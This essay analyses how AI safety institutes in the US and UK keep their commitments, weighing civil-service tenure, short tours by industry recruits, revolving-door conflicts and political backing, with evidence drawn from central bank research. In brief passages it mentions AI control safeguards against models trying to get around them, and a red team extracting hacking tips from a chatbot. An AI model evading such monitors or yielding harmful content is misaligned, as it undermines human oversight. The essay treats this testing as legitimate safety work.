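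*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, 2021) found that between 1988 and 2011, senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially early in a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. The civil service can still be stable overall, because senior officials are a small part of it. Such departures matter more at an institute with small teams, where two or three senior people may hold most of the contacts and know why the tests were designed as they were.

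All these data on American officials end before 2025 and come from a period when presidents generally left career staff in place. They are a weak guide to what happens when a president does not keep career staff in their posts.

### The objection that staff have no mandate

Voters cannot remove a test engineer as they can a president, so staff who continue a policy that the public voted against in an election look disobedient. In *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, a June 2026 White House order, President Trump called the power to dismiss policy officials for misconduct or poor performance essential to "democratic self-government by an elected President". The order also cites evidence that only a quarter of federal supervisors believe they could remove someone who performs very badly.

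Gailmard and Patty's model makes the objection harder to dismiss. In it, only officials with policy preferences of their own become experts. The politically neutral experts that civil service reformers hoped for appear only if officials and legislators already want the same things. A government that wants knowledgeable AI testers will therefore probably get people with strong views about AI.

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that a democracy should let officials act outside day-to-day politics only if legislators have set a clear goal, the public's preferences are fairly settled, and politicians would otherwise struggle to stick to that goal. The officials must also not make big choices about society's values or about who gains and loses. Keeping inflation low arguably meets these conditions. AI testing meets them less clearly,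 because people still disagree about which risks matter most.

The usual reply separates duties set by law from what staff prefer. If a statute tells an institute to test models for help with biological weapons, staff who keep doing so against a minister's wishes are obeying the legislature. But staff who quietly continue a project that the minister has lawfully cancelled are putting their own judgement above the voters'. Frazier makes the related point that NIST mostly does technical work on policies that others have set. This is a fair point, but someone still has to choose which dangers to test for, and that choice is partly political.

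The reply is weak for the US institute until Congress passes something like H.R. 9363, because a new government can lawfully change most of the institute's present duties, and staff would have no good claim to carry on regardless. An election can give ministers a mandate to stop testing for a danger, but not to report falsely that a dangerous model passed.

### When the government withdraws job protection

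Career staff depend on protection that the government can take away. The US government has removed it from some of them through Schedule Policy/Career, a new class of federal job. The Office of Personnel Management's *Schedule Policy/Career* explains that the class covers career posts that influence policy. Agencies still fill these posts on merit, but the holders lose the procedures that make dismissal slow and difficult. President Trump ordered a first version, Schedule F, in October 2020 and revived it under the new name when he returned to office in January 2025.

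OPM issued its final rule in February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, the rule also cancelled a Biden-era guarantee that employees moved against their will could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. The President's order of 3 June moved about 8,000 employees into the new class, far fewer than OPM's first estimate of 50,000. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the standard federal pay scale. The Commerce Department was among the five departments with the most positions on the list.

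The order has so far not affected NIST's technical staff. The White House list for NIST has four position numbers, all for policy advisers, and doesn't show whether any of them work at the AI institute. Scientific jobs aren't exempt, though, since Bednar found epidemiologists and physicians on the list for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Bednar expects further transfers, and suspects that the government began with mostly senior managers to improve its chances in court. In August the State Department was already looking for more posts to convert (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*).

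Unions and other groups have sued, disputing which jobs influence policy and arguing that the government cannot take away job protection without notice and a hearing. In one case, the government replied in April 2025 that the challenge was premature because the policy might never be enforced, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The June 2026 transfers undercut that argument, and Bednar expected the paused cases to resume.

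The administration has also dismissed some career officials by relying directly on Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the President. If courts accepted that argument in full, it could apply to technical staff whom no order has reclassified. Courts haven't settled the question. A full federal appeals court agreed in June to consider it (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the claim that civil service law usurps the President's power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In early December, a judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

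A government can also change the staff by changing whom it hires. OPM had asked applicants for federal jobs to write an essay naming one of Trump's executive orders and explaining how they would advance it. The union AFGE (2026) reports that a judge blocked the question nationwide in September 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment.

Court rulings may come too late to keep a team together. In September 2025, a judge ruled that the mass dismissal of probationary federal employees in February had been illegal, according to AGU's *Judge rules that probationary federal workers were fired illegally* (2025). By then, a dismissed AI tester would have had seven months to find a better-paid job.

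## The case for short tours and recruits from AI companies

AI testers can leave for better-paid jobs even if nobody dismisses them, so an institute that relies on twenty-year careers may never find the staff it needs. Supporters of a third view expect these departures. They want the institutes to hire people who have recently worked on advanced models, keep them for two or three years, and replace them with others who know what has changed since. Commitments would then last because the work would stay good enough for companies and ministers to want it, whoever does it.

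### Why recent experience might count for more than long service

Testing methods go out of date quickly. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK institute, became its chief scientist, and decided to leave after about two years. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that when the institute began research on AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them), no company had such safeguards in place, so researchers had to simulate them before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Someone who left the field in 2024 would know only the simulated versions.

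Companies also keep much of their work secret. The UK institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A former company engineer knows roughly how this training works and where it tends to go wrong, even if a confidentiality agreement prevents them from sharing the details.

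Far more people will accept government pay for two years than for ten, because AI companies pay so much more. New PhDs at these companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most US federal workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. A researcher who could earn £1 million a year at a company but takes the UK institute's top technical salary of £145,000 would lose about £1.7 million over two years and nearly £8.6 million over ten. Some of the UK staff who turned down multimillion-dollar packages call their time in government a "tour of duty", The Star reports.

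Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also used the phrase "tours of duty" before the House science committee in July 2026. He said experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector, so the US institute needed the resources to recruit talented people for such tours, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His argument was about recruitment, which is a separate matter from whether a rotating staff can keep an institute's promises.

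Irving's experience also suggests that recruits from AI companies bring the companies' assumptions with them, and that it can take some time outside to notice. When he left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the useful safety research had to happen inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take", made with "AI lab blinders on".

### Proposals for special hiring powers

NIST can already hire some critical experts outside the normal federal process. That power expires in 2027, and a bill the House science committee approved in 2024 would have extended it to 2029, according to CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Besides the 15 specially hired experts, Congress's June 2026 draft of H.R. 9363 called for a yearly report on staff shortages, with any recommendations on "temporary rotational assignments" from other agencies and from outside government. It would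 also have let the director exchange staff with institutes in friendly countries. Since "outside government" could include AI companies, Congress was at least considering true secondees.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger US institute with 80 to 150 technical staff. It recommends direct hiring, which skips the usual ranking of applicants, along with higher pay scales and retention bonuses. Because the bonuses reward people for staying, the plan is aimed more at faster recruitment than at short tours.

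The federation's proposal for a national AI laboratory would move much of the work outside the civil service. An outside organisation would run the laboratory under a long-term government contract and could compete with industry for staff. Setting up such a laboratory takes about 18 months. The researchers would work for the contractor, so a presidential order that reclassified civil servants wouldn't apply to them, though a hostile government could still cut the contract.

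### Who works at the institutes

Neither government has published a breakdown of its institute's staff by previous employer. There is no documented case of an AI company lending an employee to either institute, so the number of such secondees is unknown and could be zero.

The UK institute has been open to secondments. An early notice, the AI Safety Institute's *Senior Research Engineer*, offered to take people on secondment if their employers agreed, and the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page still mentioned secondments in November 2026. Neither proves that any company accepted the offer.

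Staff on loan from outside government are easier to find in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which used to house the AI institute. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* identified some from the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI firm Faculty. The Tony Blair Institute had hired a senior official who was leading the government's AI programme, then lent the official straight back to the same job. DSIT also offered technology experts 25 part-time placements of 12 months each, according to techUK's *DSIT opportunities*. None of these people is known to have worked at the AI institute.

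The institutes have, by contrast, clearly recruited former employees of AI companies. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, previously led governance work at OpenAI, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). The AI Security Institute's 2026 job notice, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, mentions alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among the technical staff. Paul Christiano, the US institute's first head of AI safety, had worked at OpenAI before founding a nonprofit. The Commerce Department also picked Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, as director in 2026, but reversed the decision while he was still joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

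Universities and other agencies supply people as well. Two of the UK institute's research directors, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, came from the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ to be interim director, returned there in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His is the clearest case at either institute of someone returning to a previous employer, though he moved between two parts of the same government. In the United States, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits alongside ordinary federal jobs.

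Nationality rules affect how many AI company researchers each institute can hire. The US institute employs only American citizens, while the UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. This is a considerable advantage in a field where employers recruit worldwide.

### Contracts and pay

In an early notice, the UK's AI Safety Institute asked recruits to stay for at least six months. In 2024 it advertised a post for 12 to 24 months at £85,000 to £135,000, open to temporary staff, officials on loan and secondees. It asked for at least 24 months in another notice, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*.

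The director is expected to stay longer. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* notice set a "minimum assignment duration" of three years, at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. But under the notice this minimum binds neither side, so the arrangement doesn't prevent a minister from seeking a new director after one year.

Pay for most technical posts in 2026 ranged from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, £71,525 is base salary and £73,475 is a "technical allowance". The government adds a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base salary alone, or about £20,700, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000. A good pension is one of the civil service's main rewards for staying, so this package suits someone who expects to leave fairly soon.

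The EU has chosen a middle course between short tours and permanent careers. Its AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees general-purpose AI models, has recruited technology specialists as contract agents. EU staff rules cap such contracts at six years in total. A Commission's term is five years, so an agent who stays for the maximum will work under at least two Commissions.

Japan's AI Safety Institute relies partly on officials seconded from government ministries. Their home ministries usually decide their next jobs, so any pressure on their judgement is more likely to come from a ministry than from an AI company.

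### What leaves when a tour ends

Suppose an institute has 30 technical staff who joined at evenly spaced times and all serve their full period, and that a newcomer needs six months to learn the job.

| | Two-year tours | Six-year contracts | Ten-year careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who leave each year | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Average time since joining | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| Staff still learning the job | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
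| Staff who were there four years ago | 0 | 10 | 18 |

The argument for short tours is that staff have worked outside the institute more recently. Staff on two-year tours left a company or university one year ago on average, compared with five years ago for staff on ten-year careers. The drawback is that a quarter of the short-tour staff are still learning the job, and none of them worked at the institute one presidential term ago.

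Short tours also let a government shrink an institute without dismissing anyone. If hiring stops, 30 people on two-year tours become 15 after a year and none after two. With ten-year careers, 24 would remain after two years. The US institute wasn't hiring in September 2026, and in November the UK institute's careers page listed no open technical roles. Either could be an ordinary pause between hiring rounds, but a long pause would leave an institute that relies on tours with few staff.

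Permanent contracts might not keep people either. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of US bank regulators through a large sample of public CVs. More regulators left for private jobs when the industry was booming. Their stays also became shorter over time, especially among the better educated. With AI companies now bidding for the same staff, many testers on permanent contracts may stay no longer than they would on a short tour.

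Good documentation can preserve some of what departing staff know. The UK institute has released Inspect, its software for running tests, and researchers around the world use it. Code can record many of the small choices that a written report leaves out. It is much less help with judgement, such as a tester's sense that a score is suspiciously low, and a document can't pass on a company engineer's trust in a particular person.

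Overlapping tours can pass on more of this unwritten knowledge, but they take extra staff time. If each leaver spends two months working beside a successor, 15 departures a year require 30 extra months of work, or two and a half full-time posts. With ten-year careers, the same overlap takes only half a post. Some knowledge is also lost at each handover. Two-year tours mean about five handovers in a decade, and if each one passes on 90 per cent of the unwritten knowledge, 59 per cent remains at the end. Former staff can help fill the gaps, as Irving plans to do by continuing to advise the UK institute.

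A newcomer can learn from the files that the institute used to publish certain results, but will find it harder to persuade a new minister to continue than someone who has published them under two previous ministers. On the other hand, a tester who was going to leave next spring anyway loses little by refusing to change a score today. Short tours may therefore produce staff who are willing to resist an improper order but will have left before the next one.

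### Favouring a past or future employer

Someone on a short tour has just left one employer and will soon need another, and both may be companies whose models the institute tests. Even an honest tester might give a former team the benefit of the doubt, or hesitate to embarrass a prospective employer.

Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, had invested in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, Hogarth sold the first three holdings at their value in June 2023, when the appointment began, and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth. Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share the institute's private information with outside interests. Selling meant giving up a large gain, since Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion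 at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026, The Star reports. Similar terms could put off researchers who own shares in AI companies.

US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in government matters that affect their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Unless their agency authorises it, ethics rules also generally bar them from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, a restriction that can last for half of a two-year tour. An institute that hires an engineer for their knowledge of one company's models may therefore have to keep that engineer from working on those models until the knowledge is out of date.

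Rules on leaving are looser. According to DSIT, two of its officials, neither listed as institute staff, moved to Anthropic in 2025. One, a deputy director for international AI policy, had to avoid contact with the UK government for three months and accept limits on lobbying for a year, though work on an existing agreement between Anthropic and the government was exempt. The other, a head of AI engineering, left on 1 December and started at Anthropic the next day. Both had to keep privileged information confidential, but the engineer's published conditions included no waiting period or lobbying ban.

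In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research agency, over a job at Anthropic. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy had argued that taking detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position later, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. For an institute, though, the worst damage might come earlier, because a tester who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently before making any application that an ethics officer could see.

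Christopher Adolph's *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) compares the careers of central bankers in dozens of countries with the policies they chose. Former private bankers tended to deliver lower inflation than former government officials. Adolph attributes the difference to what people absorbed in earlier jobs and the jobs they hoped to get next. Some of the difference may also reflect who made the appointment, since a government that wants low inflation can choose a banker. The private bankers' leanings happened to match the central bank's official goal, but an AI company has less reason to want what an institute promises to do, especially if the institute promises to publish flaws in the company's models.

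Credit rating agencies offer a closer parallel, because their analysts grade companies that may later hire them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Analysts who were about to move to a firm they rated had inflated its ratings but not those of the other firms they covered, which is strong, direct evidence of favouritism.

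Bank regulators don't show the same pattern. Lucca and colleagues found that more of them left for industry when enforcement was intense, although arrivals rose by more than departures. If regulators traded leniency for jobs, more would be likely to leave when enforcement was weak. Lucca and colleagues think that banks want people who understand the rules, especially when breaking them is costly. Their evidence comes from flows of staff between the sectors, so it can't rule out favours in individual cases.

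*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) follows 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator through 284 civil cases. On average, enforcement was tougher when the lawyers involved later joined firms that defend clients against the regulator. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studies firms that hired former regulators and finds that measures of their risk fell after the hire. The fall is more consistent with firms paying for expertise than for favours.

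The qualities a future employer rewards seem to matter more than the move itself. Law firms want lawyers who have won hard cases, whereas a company benefits directly when a credit analyst rates it generously. AI companies probably want both skill and leniency to some extent. The UK institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It passes such findings to the companies to fix. Breaking a model that quickly would greatly help a tester get hired by an AI company, so the hope of a job there should encourage hard testing. That hope gives testers no similar reason to insist on publishing their findings, since a company may welcome a private warning but not a public one.

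## The case that political backing and money matter more than tenure

On a fourth view, who works at an institute, and for how long, matters less than who wants the work done. If a government or a strong interest group wants it, the money arrives, good people stay and ministers respect the rules. Stable staffing is, on this view, a result of political support, and neither a fixed term nor a loyal staff will save an institute that lacks it. Even a tester with twenty years' service can't publish a report against a minister's wishes, and one who hopes for a company job has little reason to insist on publication.

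The inflation model described earlier shows how law and political support might combine to protect a governor. In it, a strict governor was safe only if the government would lose more by dismissing him than the 0.85 it stood to gain. Suppose it loses 0.3 through court cases and delay, and another 0.6 through the anger of people who want low inflation. The total loss of 0.9 exceeds the gain, so the governor stays. If the government lost only 0.6 because there was no law, or only 0.3 because the governor had no supporters, it would dismiss him.

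*Do We Really Need Central Bank Independence?* (Hayo and Hefeker, 2001) explains that in Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, two central banks with the same statute can behave quite differently because one government would lose more than the other by overriding its bank. The government never overrides the bank in the model, because the bank gives way by itself when a large enough shock hits the economy. A record with no dismissals is therefore poor evidence that a central bank is independent of its government.

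### Posen's argument about banks

In the early 1990s many economists believed that independent central banks caused low inflation, since countries that had one usually had the other. In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen developed an argument, first made in 1993, that both come from a financial sector that dislikes inflation and has the influence to oppose it. Banks tend to borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so it hurts them when governments raise interest rates sharply to end inflation. They also advise governments on monetary policy, hire former central bankers and supply candidates for governor.

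Posen needed a measure of the banks' opposition that didn't depend on how inflation turned out, and built one from four features of a country:

opposition = U + R + F − P

U is 1 if banks may work in at least two of securities, insurance and commercial lending, because similar financial firms agree more easily. R is 1 if another body supervises the banks, 0.5 if the central bank shares supervision and 0 if it supervises them alone. F is 1 in a federal country, where Posen expects organised national groups to have more influence on monetary policy. P is the probability that two random legislators belong to different parties, because a fragmented parliament favours local interests over national ones.

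A country with broad banks, shared supervision, a federal system and a P of 0.6 scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.9. That is about one standard deviation above the average of 1.05 for the 17 rich countries that Posen studied between 1950 and 1989. The results imply that its central bank would score about 0.10 above average on a legal independence index running from 0 to 1, and that its inflation would be 1.3 percentage points a year below average. Once Posen took the banks' opposition into account, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The pattern held more weakly in a sample of 32 countries that included developing ones.

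Posen didn't conclude that the law was useless. An interest group can't set interest rates itself, so it needs a central bank with the power to act, and the central bank needs defenders when its policy causes unemployment. Interest groups can also change sides. Brazil's banks had adapted their businesses to long-running, very high inflation and earned large profits from it, but their profits fell when a new currency arrived.

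Hayo and Hefeker doubt that banks always oppose inflation, because high interest rates can hide a wider gap between what banks charge borrowers and what they pay depositors. They also cite three later studies that found less support for Posen's result, or none. Another weakness of the index is that federal countries usually have more politicians who can block a change in the law, which could protect a central bank whether or not the country's bankers care about inflation. Posen's evidence that legal independence goes with certain political systems is more convincing than his evidence that bankers are the reason.

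### Public attitudes to inflation

In a 1998 study of European Union survey data, Bernd Hayo found that public attitudes to inflation were at least as closely correlated with countries' actual inflation as central banks' legal independence was. People who hate inflation may elect governments that set up strict central banks. Or the influence may run both ways, if a central bank wins public trust by keeping prices stable and that trust then protects it from the next government.

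West Germany's central bank had such protection. In 1956, when the bank refused to follow his wishes, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer threatened to change the law governing it, then dropped the idea for fear of a public outcry. The central bank in Belarus had a high degree of legal independence, but the government jailed its president and put the finance minister in the job. Japan had low inflation for years while the finance ministry strongly influenced its central bank, so a country that wants stable prices can apparently get them without giving its central bank much legal independence.

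Hayo's correlations can't separate the two explanations, and the attitudes may have an older cause. In *Why are price stability and statutory independence of central banks negatively correlated?*, de Jong found lower inflation in rich countries whose people dislike uncertainty.

If trust comes from performance, it matters whether the public can see that performance. Shoppers can judge a central bank's results by how fast prices rise. An AI safety institute whose reports stay private could do excellent work for ten years without gaining any support among voters.

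### Evidence from changes within countries

Comparing countries can't settle the argument, because Germany differs from Italy in far more than its central bank law. It is better to follow one country through a change in the law while its banks and public attitudes stay much the same. In May 1997 the new British government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates, and bond prices soon implied that investors expected lower inflation for years ahead. This happened too quickly to be explained by British bankers becoming more opposed to inflation. But investors may have been reacting partly to what the announcement revealed about the new government, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the law.

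The person in office also seems to matter. Bolhuis and colleagues found that politically motivated changes of governor raised long-term inflation expectations only when the new governor was unorthodox. But support for low inflation had presumably weakened in many of these countries before the government replaced the governor, so their study can't fully separate the effect of the new governor from the effect of weaker support either.

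Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson concluded in 2008 that reforms of central bank law reduced inflation most in countries with moderate limits on what politicians could do. Governments facing weak limits could ignore the new law, while countries with strong limits had less of a problem to fix. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez reported in 2020 that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation across 118 developing countries, especially the more democratic ones.

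These results count against the strongest version of the backing view, in which the law merely records what powerful people already want. They fit Posen's milder claim that the law needs support to work. The later finding that a central bank's legal independence poorly predicts whether politicians will interfere with it also fits this claim.

### Who would object if testing stopped

AI companies look most like Posen's banks because they are few, rich and expert. OpenAI asked US policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). When the UK institute changed its name in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive promised to keep working closely with it, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. But inflation costs a bank money every year, while the end of government testing would deprive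 an AI company of a useful outside check and also save it some trouble.

Companies may also support the institutes because the institutes can't order them to do anything. Posen expected banks to defend a central bank more readily when it didn't supervise them, although this was the weakest predictor of independence among the four features. The draft Great American AI Act would have the US institute license the auditors of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. More power over companies could turn some of the institute's best-connected supporters into opponents.

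Some legislators have already objected to limits on the institute's work. In June 2026 officials told it to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to press accounts summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He praised its reports on security flaws in Chinese models, but that argument would do less to protect a report that embarrassed an American company. The institute was still not publishing in November. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety that month.

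Security agencies want to know what AI models can do, but they may not need an AI safety institute to find out. According to Budd's letter, the executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If the US institute closed, these agencies could take over some of its testing and would have little reason to publish the results. British security officials would lose a partner if the UK institute closed, because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

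The public is the largest potential source of support and the hardest to organise. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent distrusted the leaders of AI companies. But people can want guardrails without noticing that a small office in the Commerce Department has become less active. When reports of cuts appeared in February 2025, those who spoke up included the heads of two advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Center for AI Policy, according to Fortune (2025).

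Testing has many more defenders than publishing the results, because companies and security agencies can both get what they want from private tests. That leaves only some legislators, advocacy groups and a mostly inattentive public to ask for the reports.

### What the institutes have to spend

Budgets may be a better measure of support than praise, which officials can give without committing any money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has estimated what the US institute would need to do the work the administration has given it. Roll Call (2026) reported the sums in H.R. 9363, the bill that would establish the institute in law.

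| Amount per year | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | US appropriation for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years | FedScoop |
| About $15 million | That appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years | Institute for Progress |
| $20 million | What H.R. 9363 would authorise for each year from 2027 to 2032 | Roll Call |
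| $26 million | Estimated cost of a minimal but useful US institute | Institute for Progress |
| $27 million | The President's request for fiscal 2027 | Institute for Progress |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of doing all the assigned work on preparing for advanced AI | Institute for Progress |
| £66 million, or about $88 million | UK institute's funding | AI Security Institute |
| Close to $100 million | Representative Obernolte's view of what the US institute needs | FedScoop |

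The UK figure of $88 million assumes an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound. Press reports give different ratios between the two budgets depending on whether they count the loan as part of the US budget. Transformer puts the UK budget at almost six times the American one, which matches $88 million divided by the $15 million total that includes the loan. ABC News puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which is roughly the ratio for the $10 million appropriation alone. The UK institute also has more than three times the staff. The budget gap is even wider as a share of total government spending, and the Institute for Progress calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share.

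The think tank's $84 million is close to the UK figure partly because the think tank compared its estimates with the UK institute's staffing, so the two numbers shouldn't count as independent evidence of what a good institute costs.

The think tank estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million pays for 42 people and $10 million for 28, with nothing left for computing. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. If nothing replaces it, the institute will lose funding for about 14 posts, even if no minister dismisses anyone.

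Congress has been slow to replace it. An authorisation only permits spending, and a separate appropriation has to supply the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the new fiscal year. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the sum in H.R. 9363 to $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that limited the bill to $20 million.

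The appropriation stayed at $10 million from the Biden administration into the Trump one, while the White House's attitude to AI safety changed sharply and then partly reversed. This fits poorly with the view that political backing and money matter more than tenure. Over periods this short, access to models and permission to publish may reflect political support better than the budget does.

### Predictions that separate backing from tenure

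If an institute's staffing and work both depend on political backing and money, an institute in trouble should lose money, access or influence before it loses staff. If its commitments depend instead on long-serving staff, the departures should come first and the work should suffer later, even with the budget intact.

The US institute's troubles in February 2025 roughly follow the first order. According to Axios (2025), its staff were not invited to the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and reports of planned dismissals followed about a week later. But the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also left that month, and events this close together may all have resulted from the same change of government.

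The two views also differ on what happens when a director leaves. If a director's job security protects an institute's commitments, those commitments should weaken when the director goes. If backing protects them, a well-supported institute should keep them through several directors, and a poorly supported one could drop them even under the same director.

Events in the US in 2026 gave some support to both halves of the backing prediction. In April the White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days. On 5 May, when its new director had only just started, the institute announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A day earlier, the administration was reported to be considering more oversight of AI. Access to models grew during a leadership crisis, apparently because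 the White House had become more interested in testing. In June the public reports stopped, a month before Chris Fall resigned as director.

The White House wanted tests in those weeks but not public reports, so asking whether an institute has "backing" in general makes little sense. Support for one commitment can even endanger another. ABC News reported in November that officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some hoped this would bring more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared the White House would alter or mute the findings.

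The view also risks becoming circular, because anyone can say after the fact that an institute that survived must have had support and one that declined must have lacked it. Posen avoided this by measuring political systems instead of outcomes. Researchers could take a similar approach to an AI safety institute by recording its budget, its agreements with companies and its role in government decisions before a director leaves, and then checking which commitments survive.

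Even then, backing may not come before tenure. In Carpenter's history of American agencies, long-serving bureau chiefs built the coalitions that later protected them, so tenure produced backing as well as resulting from it. The UK institute allows a cleaner test because it has had generous funding and several changes of leader. If it has dropped a commitment while its budget and access to models held steady, a lack of money can't explain it.

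## Whether legal terms hold when a government wants a leader gone

A fixed term protects a director only if a government that wants someone else can't easily get round it. Neither the US nor the UK institute has had a director with a fixed term, so the evidence comes from central banks, where governments have often wanted to replace a governor before the term ended.

In 1992 Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries for independence. Higher scores went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where practice often had little to do with the law. So they also counted how often governors changed.

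### Counting departures

The measure is simple:

turnover rate = changes of governor ÷ years observed

Five changes of governor in 25 years give a turnover rate of 0.2 a year, or an average stay of five years. Cukierman and colleagues suggested that turnover starts to threaten a central bank's independence somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25, or an average stay of four to five years. Most governments face an election about every four years. If governors typically leave sooner than that, few outlast the government that appointed them, and they have good reason to please it.

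Anyone can calculate the rate from a list of names and dates, but it counts a death, a retirement and a sacking the same. Suppose one country gives its governors three-year terms and every governor completes one. Its rate is 0.33. If another country gives governors eight-year terms but presidents force each of them out after five years, its rate is only 0.2, even though it is the country where the legal term doesn't protect governors.

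Long service can mislead too, because a governor may last for years by doing what the president wants. A low turnover rate therefore proves very little, even though a high one is a warning. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik found in 2014 that governors with ties to the ruling party keep their jobs longer, according to Bolhuis and colleagues. Arthur Burns chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, and President Nixon never removed him. But Nixon pressured Burns so heavily that the economist Thomas Drechsel has used the episode to estimate the economic effects of political pressure.

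The turnover rate is almost useless so far for AI safety institutes. The US and UK bodies are about three years old, so each departure adds about 0.33 to the annual rate.

### What makes a government replace its governor

High turnover and high inflation often go together. The early studies attributed this to insecure governors letting prices rise, but high inflation could also lead governments to sack their governors. If a war pushed up prices in ten countries and each government sacked its governor to have someone to blame, turnover and inflation would rise together, even though the sackings caused none of the inflation.

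Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2007), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?*, checked this with records from 137 countries between 1970 and 2004. A governor was more likely to leave office in a given year if inflation was high, there was an election, the government or regime was unstable, or more of the term had passed. Once they allowed for the effect of inflation on turnover, the turnover rate no longer helped explain differences in inflation between countries. They concluded that the turnover rate is a poor indicator of independence.

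That conclusion may go slightly too far. A government that sacks its governor over high inflation has still shown that it can do so. The rate may therefore help measure job security even if it does little to explain inflation.

Three years later, the same economists looked only at governors who left before their legal term ended. In *When is a central bank governor replaced?*, Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010) again found that instability and elections raised the risk of early departure, as did the share of the term already served. Early departures thus cluster around changes of power, when a fixed term should keep a governor in office. The risk was also higher in countries with more private lending relative to the size of the economy. This is in some tension with Posen's argument that bankers protect central banks, although the amount of lending is a crude measure of bankers' political influence.

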